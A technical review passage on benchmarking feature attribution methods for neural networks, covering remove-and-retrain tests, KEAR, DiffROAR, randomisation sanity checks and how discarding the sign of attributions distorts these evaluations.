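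Another response is to train the network to handle missing features, as Jethani and colleagues do with their evaluation model and Brocki and Chung do with networks trained on images with missing pixels. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, trains the network on images with one patch deleted. It then deletes each patch of a test image in turn and computes the rank correlation between the drops in output and the patches' attributions. Training and test images are then equally damaged, and because the test deletes every patch in turn, the choice of patch cannot reveal the class. The test covers only single patches, so it would not detect that two patches carry the same information, in which case deleting either one changes the output little but deleting both changes it a great deal.

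## Removing ranked features and retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) used a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", because partly erased images are unfamiliar to a network trained on intact ones. The experimenter removes the top-ranked features from every image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy counts as evidence of a better ranking.

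### What retraining measures

Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50 classifiers and three photograph datasets, ImageNet, Food 101 and Birdsnap. They ranked the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the mean of each colour channel, and trained five networks from scratch on each altered dataset.

Random removal shows how much difference retraining makes. When a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with grey, the original ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. The images still contained most of the useful information, but the original network could not process it with so many pixels greyed out.

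Accuracy after retraining therefore measures how much information about the label remains in the altered data for a network of that design, not directly what the original network used. Suppose a table holds the same measurement in two columns and the original model uses only the first. Removing that column would ruin the original model's predictions, but a new model could use the second column and lose no accuracy. A correct ranking would then score poorly under ROAR. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is gone. They test several levels of removal partly so that a late, sharp drop can reveal such copies.

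A model can also rely on a feature that is useless by itself for predicting the label, and the artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR probably contains such features. Each example has 16 features that all share some random noise, but only four also contain the signal that determines the label. The researchers fitted a linear model, then removed features in what they considered the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that have no signal. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but held until all 12 were gone when the model was retrained. They took this as proof that testing without retraining is misleading.

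But those 12 features were useful to the original model because they helped it cancel noise. If x₁ is signal plus noise and x₂ is the noise alone, then x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal. The quick fall without retraining was therefore probably genuine, because the model could no longer cancel the noise. A new model could cancel it by comparing the four remaining features with one another. On this reading, ROAR correctly showed that the signal can be recovered without the 12 features, but it underestimated how much the original model relied on them.

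### Signed and squared gradients in the original results

Using ROAR, Hooker and colleagues found that three basic methods, including plain gradients and integrated gradients, were no better than a random ranking. Two other methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients from 15 noisy copies of an image, and VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients. The average square equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so the two methods give nearly the same result when the gradients mostly cancel across the copies.

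An appendix to the paper reports the reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest. The table gives the accuracy (%) after retraining for both tests when 10% of the pixels remain.

| Dataset | Pixels that remain | Random | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad-Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Lowest-ranked 10% (ROAR) | 63.5 | 66.8 | 11.1 |
| ImageNet | Highest-ranked 10% | 63.6 | 67.6 | 63.3 |
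| Food 101 | Lowest-ranked 10% (ROAR) | 68.4 | 78.4 | 8.3 |
| Food 101 | Highest-ranked 10% | 68.1 | 78.8 | 73.1 |
| Birdsnap | Lowest-ranked 10% (ROAR) | 38.1 | 56.1 | 12.4 |
| Birdsnap | Highest-ranked 10% | 37.2 | 57.5 | 55.3 |

The plain gradient in these results was signed. Its formula in the paper has no absolute value, and the appendix separately tests squared scores, which rank pixels by magnitude regardless of sign. With squaring, all three basic methods slightly outperformed random order. The finding that gradients do no better than random therefore concerns signed gradients. Shah and colleagues cite it as background to their study of absolute gradients, to which it does not directly apply.

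The plain-gradient column also suggests why the signed ranking failed. The 10% of pixels with the lowest signed gradients were almost as useful to a new network as the 10% with the highest, and both were more useful than a random 10%. One would expect this if pixels with large gradients of either sign are informative. Pixels with near-zero gradients fall in the middle of the ranking, so neither test isolates them.

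Leakage is another possible explanation, as it was without retraining, because the pattern of removed pixels may itself reveal the class. *F-Fidelity* raises this objection to ROAR and proposes fine-tuning the network in a way that does not depend on the attributions. Such a leak could keep accuracy higher than under random removal, whether the removed pixels have the highest or the lowest gradient ranks, so the table cannot show which explanation is correct.

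Squaring a single gradient gave only a small improvement, so dropping the sign does not explain why SmoothGrad-Squared lowered ImageNet accuracy to 11.1%, or VarGrad to 10.4%. Hooker and colleagues did not settle the cause, but noticed that both methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed more scattered pixels. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR. One likely cause is that a network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not in the middle of a large gap.

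The results for kept pixels fit this account. On all three datasets, a new network did worse when trained on the top 10% of pixels ranked by SmoothGrad-Squared than on the same share ranked by the signed gradient. If SmoothGrad-Squared found the most informative pixels, keeping them should have worked at least as well. Removing a compact patch may hurt performance even if the patch alone shows too little of the image.

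### The Sign issue

Cai and colleagues largely blame what they call the "Sign issue" for gradient methods' poor results on ROAR. Removing features from the highest signed value down leaves strongly negative features in place until the end, and a retrained network can learn from them.

They state the problem in terms of mutual information, I(S; y), which measures how much knowing the features S reduces the uncertainty about whether an image belongs to class y. ROAR assumes that removing the most important features leaves almost no information about y in the rest. Any information that remains is called "residual information", and it makes the ranking look worse than it is. It can come from duplicated features, features that the original network never learned to use, or negative features.

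The features at issue are those that two classes share. Cai and colleagues call S₂ secondary evidence for class y, and a separate set S₁ primary evidence, if

I(S₁; y) > I(S₂; y) ≫ 0 and I(S₂; y*) > I(S₂; y)

where y* is another class. S₂ is informative about y but more informative about y*, so it can receive a negative attribution when someone explains y. The extended version of the paper shows how this looks in MNIST. After the researchers removed the 90% of pixels ranked highest by signed integrated gradients, what remained of a 7 resembled a 1, and what remained of a 9 resembled a 4.

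Theorem 1 states that removing features in this order, highest first, makes secondary evidence more informative about y than it was before. For example, suppose a dataset has 100 images of each digit, and a vertical stroke appears in all the 1s, in 80 of the 7s and in no other digit. At first, 80 of the 180 images with the stroke are 7s. Highest-first removal erases the stroke from the 1s, because it supports "1", but leaves it in the 7s, because it counts against "7". Every remaining image with the stroke is then a 7, and the information the stroke carries about whether an image is a 7 rises from 0.15 to 0.33 bits. A new network trained on these images can learn that the stroke means "7", although the original network used it as evidence against "7".

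The theorem does not hold in every case that fits the definition. Its proof uses a first-order approximation that requires the shared feature to be rare in the other class. Suppose there are three equally common classes, and a feature appears in every image of y* but in only 1% of the images of y. Before removal, its presence is good evidence that an image is not y. Removal erases the feature from y*, and the information it provides about y falls from 0.23 to 0.005 bits. So the Sign issue can distort ROAR, but the amount of distortion depends on how the classes share features.

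Parts of the object can also receive negative attributions, as with the weak positive contributors described earlier. Removing the features with the highest attributions first then leaves some of the object visible.

### Ranking by size or keeping the top features

The simplest remedy is |ROAR|, which removes features in order of absolute attribution, so supporting and opposing features disappear together. In an illustrated example with integrated gradients, Cai and colleagues report that this lowered accuracy after retraining to 6% below the accuracy with random removal. They still consider |ROAR| vulnerable to duplicated information, since a network may give low scores to informative features it does not need.

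Cai and colleagues prefer the reverse test, KEAR ("keep and retrain"), from the appendix by Hooker and colleagues. It keeps the features with the highest signed attributions, and higher accuracy after retraining is better. Hooker and colleagues had dismissed KEAR because it barely distinguished between methods. Cai and colleagues reply that ROAR seemed to distinguish them well only because the comparison mixed signed methods with squared ones.

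In small-scale experiments, networks were retrained on images with 90% of the pixels removed, and their accuracy was averaged over five runs. STL10 is another dataset of small photographs.

| Dataset | Random | Gradient, ROAR | Gradient, KEAR | Integrated gradients, ROAR | Integrated gradients, KEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.6 | 88.9 | 94.4 | 97.0 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 74.1 | 72.6 | 79.5 | 83.9 |
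| STL10 | 60.2 | 62.2 | 60.4 | 60.7 | 72.0 |

Under ROAR, where lower accuracy is better, integrated gradients looks much worse than random on MNIST, but under KEAR it ranks first on all three datasets. Integrated gradients has an advantage in this comparison because the researchers replaced removed pixels with its own baseline, and it gives a score of zero to any pixel already equal to that baseline. Its highest-ranked pixels are therefore visible against the replacement colour.

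Cai and colleagues suggest comparing accuracy under the two tests. If positive attributions mark the features that most directly support a prediction, accuracy should be higher under KEAR than under ROAR. This holds for integrated gradients on all three datasets, but for the gradient only on MNIST. The extended version confirms that their "vanilla gradient" is the signed derivative of the class's softmax output, so the pixels with the most positive gradients need not support the class.

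Full retraining takes a lot of computation and lets the new network learn rules that the original never used. KAFT-C ("keep and fine-tune the classification head") therefore keeps the top-ranked features but retrains only the last layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs, it is about 100 times faster than KEAR. Because the earlier layers stay fixed, the result reflects the original network more closely, though the retrained last layer can still combine those layers' outputs differently.

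Cai and colleagues pair it with |RAFT-C|, which removes features by size and also retrains only the last layer. Their overall score, ΔAcc, is the area between the two accuracy curves from 10% to 90% removal. It equals a tenth of the sum of the nine accuracy differences, so a score of 2.84 means an average difference of about 3.2 percentage points.

The table gives this score for two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet50 and SwinT (a transformer), together with the accuracy when half the pixels remain.

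| Network | Ranking | Top half kept, by signed value (higher is better) | Top half removed, by size (lower is better) | ΔAcc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Random | 38.1 | 38.1 | – |
| ResNet50 | Gradient | 32.4 | 27.7 | 2.84 |
| ResNet50 | Gradient times input | 43.4 | 24.2 | 13.04 |
| ResNet50 | Integrated gradients | 50.1 | 20.9 | 21.50 |
| SwinT | Random | 45.4 | 45.4 | – |
| SwinT | Gradient | 43.3 | 49.2 | −5.02 |
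| SwinT | Gradient times input | 50.3 | 46.7 | 2.14 |
| SwinT | Integrated gradients | 52.0 | 48.0 | 3.31 |

On ResNet50, ranking features by the gradient's signed value does worse than ranking them at random, while ranking them by its size does clearly better than random. ΔAcc combines the two results, so 2.84 is not a score for either the signed or the absolute gradient. About three quarters of the gap between the gradient and gradient times input comes from the half of the test that uses signed values. Ranking by the gradient's size throughout might well narrow the gap, but the paper does not report such a test.

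Dropping the sign does not help on SwinT. When at least 20% of pixels are removed, removing those with the largest absolute gradients does less damage than removing random ones. Gradient times input and integrated gradients, ranked by absolute value, are close to random there.

Cai and colleagues suggest that SwinT's output may be saturated along most of the path from the baseline, or that interactions between pixels may cancel. They illustrate the second possibility with f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)². At the input (1, 1), gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline both give each feature a score of 0, even though setting either feature to zero changes the output from 0 to 1. Because both features score 0, ranking by absolute value cannot recover their importance.

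### DiffROAR and feature leakage

The Sign issue does not affect Shah and colleagues' comparison of the highest- and lowest-ranked pixels, because they ranked by absolute gradient. They call their measure DiffROAR:

DiffROAR(k) = PredPower(top k%) − PredPower(bottom k%)

The PredPower of a set of pixels is the best accuracy that a network of a given design can reach when it sees only those pixels and the rest are set to zero. Retraining the network on these inputs gives an estimate. Subtracting the PredPower of the lowest-ranked pixels from that of the highest-ranked pixels gives a positive number when the highest-ranked pixels are more informative, and zero on average for a random ranking.

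The experiments used simple fully connected networks on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and ResNets on CIFAR-10 and the ten-class version of ImageNet. With ordinary training, DiffROAR was positive on SVHN, about the same as for random rankings on Fashion MNIST, and negative on the other two datasets when less than about 40% of the pixels remained. Networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations had positive scores on SVHN and Fashion MNIST at every level below 100%, and did reasonably well on the other two datasets. Three other network designs gave similar results on CIFAR-10. With 20% of the pixels kept, their scores were roughly −5, 2 and 1 points after ordinary training and about 15 after adversarial training.

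These results are compatible with the slight advantage over random that Hooker and colleagues found for squared gradients. In their test, the lowest-ranked pixels were less useful than random ones. DiffROAR compares the lowest-ranked pixels with the highest-ranked ones, which may be even less useful if they are bunched together.

Multiplying the gradient by the sign of the input worked better than the absolute gradient in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network when few pixels remained. But Shah and colleagues conclude that such signed rankings do not reliably put the more informative pixels first, in ordinary or adversarially trained networks.

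Like ROAR, DiffROAR assumes that a retrained network learns the same features as the original. To avoid this assumption, Shah and colleagues built the BlockMNIST dataset, in which the informative pixels are known in advance. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains the same pattern in every image.

The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so they did not need it. Yet the absolute gradient highlighted both the digit and the pattern in ordinary networks. It highlighted only the digit in adversarially trained networks, and in ordinary networks when the digit was always at the top.

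They call this effect feature leakage. The gradient for one image highlights places where the digit appears in *other* images. They also prove a version of it for a simplified dataset and a very wide network with one hidden layer. In an example with ten positions, the signal (+1 or −1) appears in one of the first five, and every other value is zero. The theorem guarantees a solution in which the loss gradient has the same size at all five possible positions and is zero at the rest, so the absolute gradient can't show which of the five holds the signal in a given input.

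This is correct as a measure of sensitivity, because putting a digit-like pattern in the empty position would change the output. Shah and colleagues warn that a reader could still conclude that the network relied on the uninformative block. In the simplified dataset, gradient times input would solve the problem, because the four unused positions are zero, which makes their products zero. It would not fully solve the problem in BlockMNIST, where the uninformative block contains white lines.

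### Retraining on tabular data

ROAR can also use a single ranking for a whole dataset. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) does this for two tables, Adult Income (104 columns) and Credit Card Default (23 columns). It averages each column's absolute attributions over the training rows, replaces the top 5% to 50% of columns with their means, and retrains. Because every row loses the same columns, the choice of columns cannot reveal a row's label. Using absolute values also rules out the sign issue.

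On Adult Income, accuracy still rose from 81.5% with all the columns to a peak of about 82.0% to 82.1% with 5% to 10% of them removed. This happened for four of the five attribution methods, including gradient times input and integrated gradients. On Credit Card Default, accuracy stayed below the original 77.4% throughout.

Katakam suggests that the retrained network switched to correlated columns. Adult Income has many of these because preprocessing splits each categorical feature, such as occupation, into one column per value, and the contents of a removed column can largely be inferred from the others. This explains why accuracy might not fall, but not why it would rise. Having fewer columns may have reduced overfitting. The rise may also be partly chance, since half a percentage point is only about 50 of the 9,045 test cases and the paper includes no significance tests. A rise above the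 original accuracy does not by itself show that a ranking has a sign error or leaks the label.

The methods also scored almost the same on this test. On Adult Income, average accuracy from 0% to 50% removal was about 78.8% with gradient times input and 80.1% with AGOP-IxG, the paper's own method. Lower accuracy is better here, so the older method did slightly better. AGOP-IxG filters each gradient through a matrix built from the gradients of the whole training set, then multiplies the result by each feature's distance from its mean.

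On artificial data with known answers, the difference was much larger and went the other way. In a linear task where 15 of the 20 features were irrelevant, gradient times input gave those 15 features 30% of the total attribution, and AGOP-IxG gave them 7%. Katakam attributes the contrast to the averaging, since ROAR here tests one ranking for the whole table, while the artificial tasks test each row's attributions.

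## Comparing attribution maps with and without the sign

Researchers can also test an attribution method without removing features, by comparing two attribution maps for the same input. One test compares maps from a trained network and a network with random weights, which should differ if the method is good. Another compares maps from two methods applied to the same network. In both tests, dropping the signs before comparing the maps can raise their correlation from near 0 to near 1.

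### Replacing the learned weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map cannot help debug a network if it looks the same after random numbers replace the learned weights. They randomised the layers one after another, from output to input, and measured the rank correlation between each new map and the original. They differentiated the class logit in Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and in smaller networks trained on MNIST and Fashion MNIST.

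With signs kept, the correlation on Inception v3 fell to about zero for the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. With absolute values, it stayed high for gradient times input and integrated gradients. The bird in their example was still visible after several rounds of randomisation. They judged that the gradient passed the test. An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), used only absolute values. In that paper, the gradient's correlation dropped at first and then held fairly steady through the middle layers, but in the lowest layers it changed more than any other method's.

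### Why the sizes stay similar

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the input image, which stays the same when the weights change. The table shows made-up gradients for three pixels, from a trained network and a random one.

| Pixel | Value | Gradient, trained | Gradient, random | Product, trained | Product, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 1.4 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
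| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | −1.2 | 1.5 | −1.2 |

Both sets of products rank the pixels 3, 2, 1 by absolute value, so their rank correlation is +1. When ranked by signed value, the order is 3, 1, 2 for the trained model and 2, 1, 3 for the random one, so the correlation is −1. The absolute gradients also rank the pixels in opposite orders, so the agreement between the absolute products comes entirely from the pixel values.

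Logarithms separate the two influences:

log |x_i g_i| = log |x_i| + log |g_i|

If the two networks' gradients are unrelated to each other and to the image, only the first term is common to both maps. If the gradients also vary equally in the two networks, the correlation between the logarithms is

Var(log |x|) / (Var(log |x|) + Var(log |g|))

For pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and Gaussian gradients, this is 1 / (1 + 1.23), or 0.45. But a random gradient is as likely to be positive as negative, so the signs of the products match only half the time and the signed correlation averages zero.

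Adebayo and colleagues compared real maps with random noise to see what their similarity measures give for unrelated maps. The rank correlations were within 0.001 of zero, with or without signs. But they did not multiply the noise by the image, so the check did not measure the similarity that this multiplication creates.

### The reply about signs and black pixels

*A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) traced the workshop paper's result for integrated gradients to the choices to drop the signs and to include pixels whose attribution has to be zero. With a black baseline, those are the black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image. Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test on 50 MNIST images.

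| Integrated gradients compared | Rank correlation after randomisation |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | Nearly 1.0 |
| Absolute values, non-black pixels only | About 0.4 |
| Signed values, all pixels | 0.0 |

The first row follows from how ranks work. In an absolute ranking, the black pixels tie for last place in both maps, and everything else ranks above them. If a share z of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other scores are unrelated, the rank correlation is

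ρ = 3z / (3z + (1 − z)²)

This gives a correlation of 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. In a signed ranking, the zeros fall in the middle, and they do not raise the correlation if positive and negative values are roughly balanced. In that case, keeping the signs fixes both problems.

The 0.4 in the second row comes from multiplying by the image. Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the same images by pairs of random vectors and got an average correlation of 0.424, about where the network's curve levelled off. Researchers who use absolute values should therefore compare their correlations on this dataset with 0.42, not zero.

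An average signed correlation of zero can also mislead. If randomising the output layer reversed the sign of every attribution in half of the trials and changed nothing in the rest, the average would be zero, even though each map was either identical to the original or its exact negative. Reporting the individual correlations would reveal this.

Sundararajan and Taly also objected to displays of absolute values, which give supporting and opposing pixels the same colour. When they coloured positive and negative attributions differently, parts of an "8" changed from positive to negative as they randomised the network, and attributions that had followed whole strokes became disjointed. They rescaled every map to the same range, so the pictures stayed just as bright even though the sum of the attributions approached zero as the layers became random.

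They said they had not shown the method to be trustworthy, and they tested only integrated gradients on MNIST. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which came out after the reply, reports the correlations with and without the sign. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels. The signs of gradient times input and integrated gradients changed, but the shape of the digit remained visible. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

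### Images and text

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) computed integrated gradients with and without the multiplication to isolate its effect. On an Inception network, the maps without it looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, while the maps with it still showed the image. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, was about half as high without the multiplication. Yet the rank correlation was close to zero for both versions after they randomised only the last layer. It stayed close to zero across ten trials per layer, which makes a mixture of copies and negatives of the original map unlikely.

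SSIM and the rank correlation disagree partly because SSIM rewards shared blank areas even when the signs are kept. One of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both patches are nearly flat, C dominates and the factor is close to 1. Multiplying by the input flattens the same patches in both maps wherever the image is close to the baseline. Adebayo and colleagues computed SSIM on signed maps, so their high SSIM values do not show that the signs survived.

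For text, Kokhlikyan and colleagues used a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Both versions of integrated gradients changed as soon as they randomised the first layer, with cosine similarities and rank correlations centred near zero. They explain that embeddings have less visible structure than images, and that summing the scores across a token's embedding lets positive and negative values cancel.

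This sensitivity is not necessarily an advantage, since even a small disturbance can change a sum whose terms nearly cancel. The correlations for text also varied more from trial to trial. Short sentences alone would produce this variation, since the correlation between two random rankings of seven tokens has a standard deviation of 0.41. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplication, which takes little computation and shows how much of the map comes from the image.

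### What remains of the criticism

The signs of integrated gradients and gradient times input depend heavily on the network's weights, so the claim that these methods ignore the weights is wrong. The warning about pictures still holds, because people usually look at heatmaps, and a heatmap of absolute products can look convincing even when the network has learned nothing.

The criticism of Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU unit, also holds in the original experiments. Its maps barely changed no matter how many layers had random weights. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues show nearly identical maps of a hand X-ray from two networks, one trained to estimate age from the bones and one with random weights.

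Even so, the test is a poor way to rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues prove in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that pure noise gets nearly the best possible score under SSIM, because two noise maps are uncorrelated. This gives noisy gradients an unfair advantage. In their occlusion test, which covers parts of the image with a blurred copy, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, the reverse of the randomisation result.

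Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay somewhat similar to the original when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above cannot make the output depend on it. The grass should score near zero before and after randomisation, which legitimately raises the similarity of absolute maps. This argument applies only while the lower layers keep their learned weights, so it does not justify a map staying similar after all layers are randomised.

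*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raises a different doubt, concluding that the test may be too weak to separate the methods even when done carefully. Its experiments used images with two objects and a network trained to label only one of them, so that a correct map would differ clearly from a random network's. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed. The test is most useful for catching a method, or a bug in the code, that ignores the weights.

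### Randomisation tests since 2025

Newer versions of the test still differ in how they treat signs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports the "absolute rank correlation" for a transformer that classifies images. The phrase could mean either a correlation between absolute scores or the absolute value of a correlation. Under the second reading, a map with every sign reversed would count as identical to the original.

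*qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised all the weights of a vision transformer and compared the maps in several ways. The table gives three of the six methods. For unrelated maps, the expected overlap between the top 10% of scores is about 0.10.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
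| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records the output, looks unchanged when measured by cosine similarity but completely changed on the other two measures. The paper rightly warns that smooth maps inflate the cosine, which is near 1 whenever all the scores are close to the same positive number, whatever their order. The cosine of 0.628 for integrated gradients may also be uninformative. Two maps of independent Gaussian noise have a cosine of about zero with signs and 2/π, or 0.64, without them, so unrelated absolute maps would give a similar value. Four of the other five methods had lower rank correlations and lower overlaps than integrated gradients, although the paper calls it the most clearly sensitive method on all its measures.

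*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains graph-based models of the Earth system, avoids Spearman's correlation because many near-zero attributions would inflate it. It compares scores with Pearson's correlation and ranks with Kendall's, which counts the pairs of features that two rankings put in the same order. Kendall's correlation has a similar weakness. If the same 80% of features have absolute scores of zero in both maps and the other scores are unrelated, the version that adjusts for ties is about 0.89. The paper also compares random models with one another, which is a better safeguard because it shows how much similarity arises without any training.

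### Agreement between two methods

The second kind of test compares explanations with each other, without a random network. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists what makes two explanations disagree. Twenty-one mentioned differences in the top features, 19 differences in sign and 18 differences in feature order. One described a refused loan where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

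They turned these answers into measures. Each takes the k features with the largest absolute attributions from both maps, then counts features and divides by k:

- **feature agreement:** features in both top-k lists
- **rank agreement:** features in both lists at the same position
- **sign agreement:** features in both lists with the same sign
- **signed rank agreement:** features in both lists with the same position and sign

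The four-feature model shows how much these can differ. For label 1, gradient times input is (2, −3, 2.5, 1.5) for the score and (−0.238, +0.358, −0.298, −0.179) for the loss. The table uses k = 3 and also compares the score gradient, (2, −3, 0.5, −1), with gradient times input for the score.

| Measure | Gradient times input: score and loss | Score: gradient and gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
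| Feature agreement | 1 | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | 1 | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | 0 | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0 | 0.33 |

The first two maps have the same top features in the same order but with opposite signs, even though they represent the same evidence. A feature agreement of 1 with a sign agreement of 0 is therefore a good reason to check which function each program differentiates.

Krishna and colleagues found a feature agreement of 0.61 between the top 11 words chosen by the gradient and by gradient times input on news articles. Random lists would have an agreement of about 0.25, since 11 words is a quarter of the average text. For most pairs of methods, though, rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the gradient and gradient times input consistently disagreed strongly, while gradient times input and integrated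 gradients consistently agreed.

Feature agreement on COMPAS needs careful interpretation because the dataset has only seven features and the main comparison uses the top five. Any two top-five lists must share at least three features, so agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and random lists average 0.71. A value of 0.61 would be strong agreement for the news articles but worse than chance on COMPAS.

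The gradient and gradient times input differ in sign wherever a feature's value is negative, so their sign agreement is not very informative about the network. Subtracting each column's mean can therefore lower the agreement without changing any prediction. More broadly, Sarpong and Commey point out that disagreement is informative only between methods meant to compute the same quantity, and they advise checking first that both explain the same output.

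Recent comparisons of attribution maps often discard the sign by taking absolute values first. Xie and Al-Moubayed left out features with zero scores so that these would not inflate the rank correlation between methods, but they compared absolute scores for their small neural network, so the correlation does not show whether the methods agreed on sign. *Playing the network backward* (2026) also takes absolute values before measuring how much adding noise to the image changes a map. If the noise reversed every sign but left the magnitudes unchanged, the map would get a perfect stability score.
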